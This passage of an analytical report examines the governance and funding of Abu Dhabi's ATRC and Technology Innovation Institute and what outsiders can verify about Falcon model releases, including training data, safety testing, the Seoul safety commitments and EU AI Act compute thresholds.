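Gulf Today's *UAE President establishes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2024) identified Tahnoon, the council's new chairman, as Deputy Ruler. He was also the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42. His rank makes a request from AIATC hard to decline, whether or not it is legally binding. His security post matters because TII began with research centres in cryptography, directed energy and secure systems. It also matters because the UAE needs American approval to import the most advanced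 AI chips, and he has dealt with the US government on this himself. As G42's chairman, he had an interest in how Abu Dhabi divides its money and computing power between a state laboratory and a company.

Control of investment, a third way in which AIATC might stand above TII, depends largely on MGX.

### MGX

AIATC announced MGX on 11 March 2024, seven weeks after its own creation. The UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes MGX as a technology investment company with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. The chief executives of both partners were already on AIATC, and Tahnoon became MGX's chairman. By early 2025 Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao were also on the board, which therefore included four of AIATC's six original members.

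There is no public evidence that MGX money reaches TII. The embassy's announcement does not mention TII, and MGX's best-known investments are in American companies such as OpenAI, whose models compete with Falcon. Investors normally expect shares in return, but ATRC probably owns all of TII and has shown no sign of selling any of it.

MGX could still provide money indirectly by buying a stake in AI71 or another VentureOne company, though this would pay for products more than for training new models. It could also sponsor a particular project at ATRC, which may spend such money outside its approved budget. Al Mubarak, as vice-chair of MGX and a member of ATRC's 2023 board, would have been well placed to arrange either.

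The stronger financial link between AIATC and TII is the ordinary budget, in which Al Zaabi and Khaled both have a say through offices they hold outside AIATC. AIATC draws up financing plans, but no announcement gives it the right to approve or cut ATRC's appropriation.

### August to October 2026

In August 2026, Mohamed bin Zayed created another body, the National Programme for Advanced Science and Technology. He created it as President of the UAE, so it is a federal programme, not part of Abu Dhabi's government. According to Al Bayan, Mansour bin Zayed, a vice-president of the UAE, chairs its higher committee, and Abdullah bin Zayed, the foreign minister, is his deputy. Both are brothers of the President. The committee approves the programme's priorities, policies and budget, and reports to the President and the prime minister.

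The programme's six tracks range from technical education and national service to research and innovation. Al Bayan's account gives no budget figure and does not name ATRC or TII. Al Bannai, Al Jaber and Ahmed Al Mazrouei are on both the committee and AIATC.

The decision does not appear to change who directs ATRC, because a federal committee has no authority over it under Law 14. The decision may give TII a new source of money. If the research track funds work at TII, the committee could attach conditions to the grant, and Al Bannai would be helping to approve a budget that benefits his own organisation.

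All eleven members of AIATC met on 6 October 2026. They reviewed the UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the recruitment of specialists, support for open-source models and the emirate's plan to run its government entirely on AI by 2027. Al Bayan reported no decisions on these subjects or on ATRC. It did not name the open-source models; Falcon is a likely candidate, but the AI university also releases open models. Saif Saeed Ghobash, secretary-general of the Executive Council, also attended, which suggests that the Executive Council follows AIATC's work closely and perhaps expects to act on it.

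Six days later Al Bayan reported that Hamdan bin Mohammed, the Crown Prince of Dubai and the UAE's defence minister, had attended an ATRC meeting as a guest. He watched a presentation by Tactica AI, a company that uses technology developed at TII. Its software combines data from many sources into a live picture of events and recommends responses, for defence, security, crisis management and city administration. The director of the defence minister's office also attended.

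This report also mentioned no decision about ATRC's governance and did not list Khaled among those present. The event may have been more like a demonstration for an important customer than a board meeting. Hamdan has no formal role in ATRC under Law 14, but a defence ministry that buys from companies built on TII's research could have a good deal of influence over what TII studies next.

### Who runs ATRC and TII

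Khaled is the last known chairman of ATRC's board. Al Bannai has been secretary-general since May 2020, and Al Bayan also lists him as adviser to the President on strategic research and advanced technology. The advisory post gives him a direct line to the Ruler that bypasses both AIATC and the Executive Council, so an instruction about Falcon could reach him without appearing in either body's papers.

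ATRC also has a director-general, Shahab Abu Shahab. Law 14 does not provide for that post, but it lets the secretary-general delegate powers in writing to senior employees, which is probably how Abu Shahab got his powers. No public document shows which powers Al Bannai has delegated.

Najwa Aaraj was TII's chief executive in 2025, but it is not certain that she still held the post in December 2026. Chaouki Kasmi was its chief innovation officer in October 2026. He is also a co-founder of Tactica AI, the company that presented to the defence minister, so he has a position at both the laboratory that developed the technology and the company that sells it. Universities and public laboratories often allow this, usually with rules on who negotiates the licence and who shares in the profits. Neither TII's rules for such cases nor the terms on which Tactica uses TII's technology appear to be public.

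## What outsiders can check about a Falcon release, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders cannot see ATRC's accounts or the auditors' reports, so most of what they can check about Falcon comes from the papers and files that TII publishes with each release. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three models. *Falcon-H1* (2025) is the technical report on a later family with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. TII announced Falcon-Emirati, its October 2026 dialect model, through the state news agency, and Al Bayan printed the agency's text.

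| | Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B (2023) | Falcon-H1 (2025) | Falcon-Emirati, as announced (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable, in over 30 versions | Access through Falcon Chat; no mention of a download |
| Training data | Mostly web text; large extract released | Sources and proportions; some data proprietary | Three kinds of text, no amounts |
| Compute | Chips and total operations | Chips, parameters and tokens | Parameters only |
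| Safety tests | Language and coding tests; alignment left for later | TruthfulQA, but no listed test of dangerous requests | Dialect test only |
| Known risks | Limitations section and model card | Weak recall in very long documents | None; general warnings for its parent model |
| Who approved the release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who paid | Presumably ATRC; amount unknown | Presumably ATRC; amount unknown | Presumably ATRC; amount unknown |

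### Data and safety tests

The 2023 release is the only one of the three with a large sample of the training text. Most of Falcon 180B's training text came from RefinedWeb, a collection of 5 trillion tokens of web text that TII filtered and stripped of duplicates. TII released 600 billion of those tokens. Anyone can search this sample for a particular book or website, but it is only 12 per cent of RefinedWeb, so a failed search is weak evidence that Falcon 180B was not trained on the text.

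Safety received less attention. "The Falcon Series of Open Language Models", by Almazrouei and colleagues, deals mainly with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, to future work. Its evaluations cover common sense, question answering and code. The paper also ranks Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world, beside GPT-4 and PaLM-2 Large. By that account, TII gave away one of the most capable models of its day before publishing any work on aligning it.

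*Falcon-H1* gives the proportions of each kind of training data. For the 34B model, raw web text fell from 40 per cent of the data at the start of training to under 15 per cent at the end, when 52 per cent was text that other AI models had rewritten. The paper describes these models as "a diverse set of internal and external open models". Their errors and biases could have passed into Falcon, and outsiders trying to trace them would need to know which models TII used. Some of the remaining data was proprietary.

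TII took some precautions with the data. Fluent speakers rated offensive words in the languages other than English, and TII discarded web pages whose words added up to a high score. It also removed email and IP addresses from computer code.

The benchmarks in the report cover reasoning, mathematics, science, code, instruction following, multilingual ability and long documents. TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, comes closest to a safety test. The 34B chat model scored 65.3 on it, lower than three of the six rival models compared. None of the benchmarks measures whether a model refuses to help with a crime.

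Falcon-H1 may still have learned to refuse such requests. About half of the data for its first round of instruction training came from Tulu 3, an open collection from the Allen Institute for AI that includes example refusals. But TII used only part of the collection, and a model trained on refusals may comply when a user rephrases the request. A published test would show whether Falcon-H1 refuses these requests.

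TII built Falcon-Emirati by further training an earlier model, Falcon-H1-Arabic, on Emirati content, formal Arabic texts about Emirati culture, and synthetic text based on material about the Emirati dialect. The model scored 84.83 per cent on Alyah, a test of everyday speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry, and beat every open-source model in the comparison. Al Bayan's report quotes Najwa Aaraj as TII's chief executive, so she still held the post in October 2026, but it does not identify who approved the release.

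The warnings for the parent model are brief. Technology Innovation Institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) cautions that the models may be biased or invent information, and that nobody should rely on them alone for medical, legal or financial decisions. It recommends testing and safeguards before any sensitive use. It also promotes the 34B version for legal analysis and medical summaries. These uses are consistent with the warnings if a professional checks the output, but the advice leaves most of the safety testing to the customer.

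In November 2026 Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, suggested in Al Bayan that Falcon-Emirati and TII's speech model could let people deal with government offices in their own dialect and could help with clinical records. For these uses, a hospital or ministry would need to know how often the model gets a dose or a legal deadline wrong, which a dialect score doesn't measure.

### The Seoul commitments

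TII has published less about safety than it promised. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists TII among the first sixteen signatories. The commitments are voluntary, and each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government published the commitments on 21 May 2024 and added more signatories on 7 February 2025, a few days before the deadline, according to its page of the same title (2024).

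The signatories promised to do the following:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them
- withhold a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds
- assign responsibility for safety inside the organisation
- publish how they carry all this out, except where publication would itself be dangerous or reveal sensitive commercial information
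- explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks

A framework that matched these promises would fill several gaps in the table. It would describe the tests a Falcon model must pass and probably show which office at TII or ATRC can stop a release.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed TII as one of six signatories that had not published one, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. No TII framework from 2026 is known either. If none exists, TII is about 22 months late.

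METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies out of twenty signatories. One of the twelve is G42, which is also from Abu Dhabi, so local secrecy does little to excuse TII's lack of a published policy.

The wording of the commitments gives TII a better excuse, because they apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". TII compared Falcon-H1 with open models of up to about 109 billion parameters, and by late 2026 the leading American models were far more capable. TII could reasonably say that it has no frontier model to assess. But it signed the commitments eight months after releasing a model that its own researchers had ranked in the world's top three, and it could have explained in a few pages why Falcon no longer qualifies and what would change that. METR has written a sample framework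 for developers that have not reached the frontier.

A published framework also lets outsiders see when a developer changes its policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged the company to reverse a change in version 3.0. TII may have internal rules that are just as strict, but outsiders would have no way to know if it weakened them.

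### The European and American thresholds

The European Union's AI Act is the most important binding law outside the UAE that could apply to Falcon. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including foreign companies and public bodies, and offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

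The sum behind the cost estimate for Falcon 180B works here too. For Falcon-H1-34B, with 33.6 billion parameters and about 18 trillion training tokens, it gives:

6 × 33.6 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 38% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 33.6 billion | about 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 36% |
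| Falcon-H1-7B | 7.59 billion | about 12 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 5.5% |

TII's own figures support the estimate for Falcon 180B. Almazrouei and colleagues put its training compute at 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is again about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Falcon-Emirati is almost certainly far below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations too. TII trained its parent family on about 300 billion tokens. If that family's 7B version started from Falcon-H1-7B, as seems likely, this training brought the 7B version's total to about 5.6 × 10²³ operations. The extra training on Emirati material would have had to use nearly seventeen times as many operations as all the earlier training to reach the threshold.

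The rewritten data makes Falcon-H1-34B's total training computation harder to estimate, because the Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Rewriting text takes roughly four operations per parameter for each token, including reading the original. If AI models rewrote half of Falcon-H1-34B's 18 trillion training tokens, they would have needed an average of about 177 billion parameters to push the total over the threshold. TII probably used much smaller models, since it considered how much computation they required when choosing them.

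The Act exempts developers of open models below the threshold from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, as long as the parameters are public and the licence is free and open. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. An open model above the threshold loses the exemption, and its developer must also test it for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

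It is doubtful whether Falcon's general licence qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety, but Falcon's licence also bans disparaging people and lets TII add prohibitions later. The hosting limits in Falcon 180B's licence would almost certainly have disqualified that model. If the Commission rejected the general licence, TII would have to give regulators documentation of its training and testing on request, but would not have to publish it.

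These duties began in August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. Falcon-H1 was available by July 2025, so it has the later deadline. Falcon-Emirati came out after the rules took effect, but TII could argue that it is a further version of Falcon-H1. It is not known whether TII has published a training-data summary for either.

California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 28 times the estimated training compute of Falcon-H1-34B. In Abu Dhabi, the laws that govern ATRC and its auditors do not set a safety standard for AI models.

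### Does opaque state funding weaken accountability?

Developers usually have to explain themselves to whoever can cut off their money. Members of a parliament that approves a public budget can ask what a laboratory spent and produced. Investors can demand accounts and sell their shares, and an independent board can dismiss a chief executive. Journalists can alert all of these groups to a problem.

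TII faces little pressure of this kind. ATRC's budget is secret, TII has no known outside investors, and senior officials and heads of state-owned companies dominated the last known ATRC board. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law criminalizes spreading false news online or damaging the state's reputation, which discourages critical reporting. Both of Al Bayan's articles on the October models came from the state news agency and quoted only people from ATRC and TII. Falcon may be safe, but nobody in Abu Dhabi outside the government could make TII explain a release that went wrong.

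TII's best defence is that anyone can examine its models. Hacid made a version of this argument in November, when he said that sharing models, tests and research builds trust. The argument works well for Falcon-H1, because a university could test the 34B model for dangerous answers without asking TII and publish whatever it found. It could also retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, which is much harder with a closed model.

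Outsiders can learn little about the training data from a model's weights, and nothing about who approved or paid for the release. Their tests also come too late to prevent a mistake, since TII cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Outside checks are weaker still for Falcon-Emirati if it is available only through Falcon Chat. Outsiders could then send it questions, but TII could change the model between tests.

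The state audits ATRC, and probably TII as well. Its auditors should be able to find out who paid for Falcon 180B, because TII trained it on rented Amazon servers and must have received invoices. However, the auditors report in secret and do not assess model safety. Their audits make it harder for TII to waste the Ruler's money, but they do not give outsiders any of the information missing from the table.

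Private laboratories also withhold information. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the cost of training each model, and they reveal less than TII about parameters and training data. The Future of Life Institute found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers, including these two, sometimes lack numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". TII therefore looks fairly open on the first three rows of the table, at least until Falcon-Emirati.

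Outsiders can learn much more about safety tests and known risks from the leading private companies than from TII. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the outside group METR evaluate their models, and METR has published its findings. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, has had early access to OpenAI models and has also published results.

These arrangements are limited because the companies choose the evaluators and decide what they may see. But early access lets outsiders find problems before a model is released, while downloadable weights can be tested only afterward. TII has no known equivalent. Its models arguably need less scrutiny because they are less capable, but TII has a stronger reason to allow outside testing before release, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

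Public money also has advantages. A laboratory that does not need to make a profit can give its work away, as TII did in 2023 when it dropped Falcon 40B's royalties after a week. Researchers and small companies gained a capable model they could study and change, which a private developer with investors to repay might have kept closed.

This is a good reason for governments to fund open models, and they can do so while disclosing the cost. French public research agencies supported BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, with a computing grant that its organisers valued at about €3 million. ATRC could publish a similar figure for Falcon and still offer the model for free. State funding does not guarantee openness, however, since a government can decide at any time to keep its next model private.
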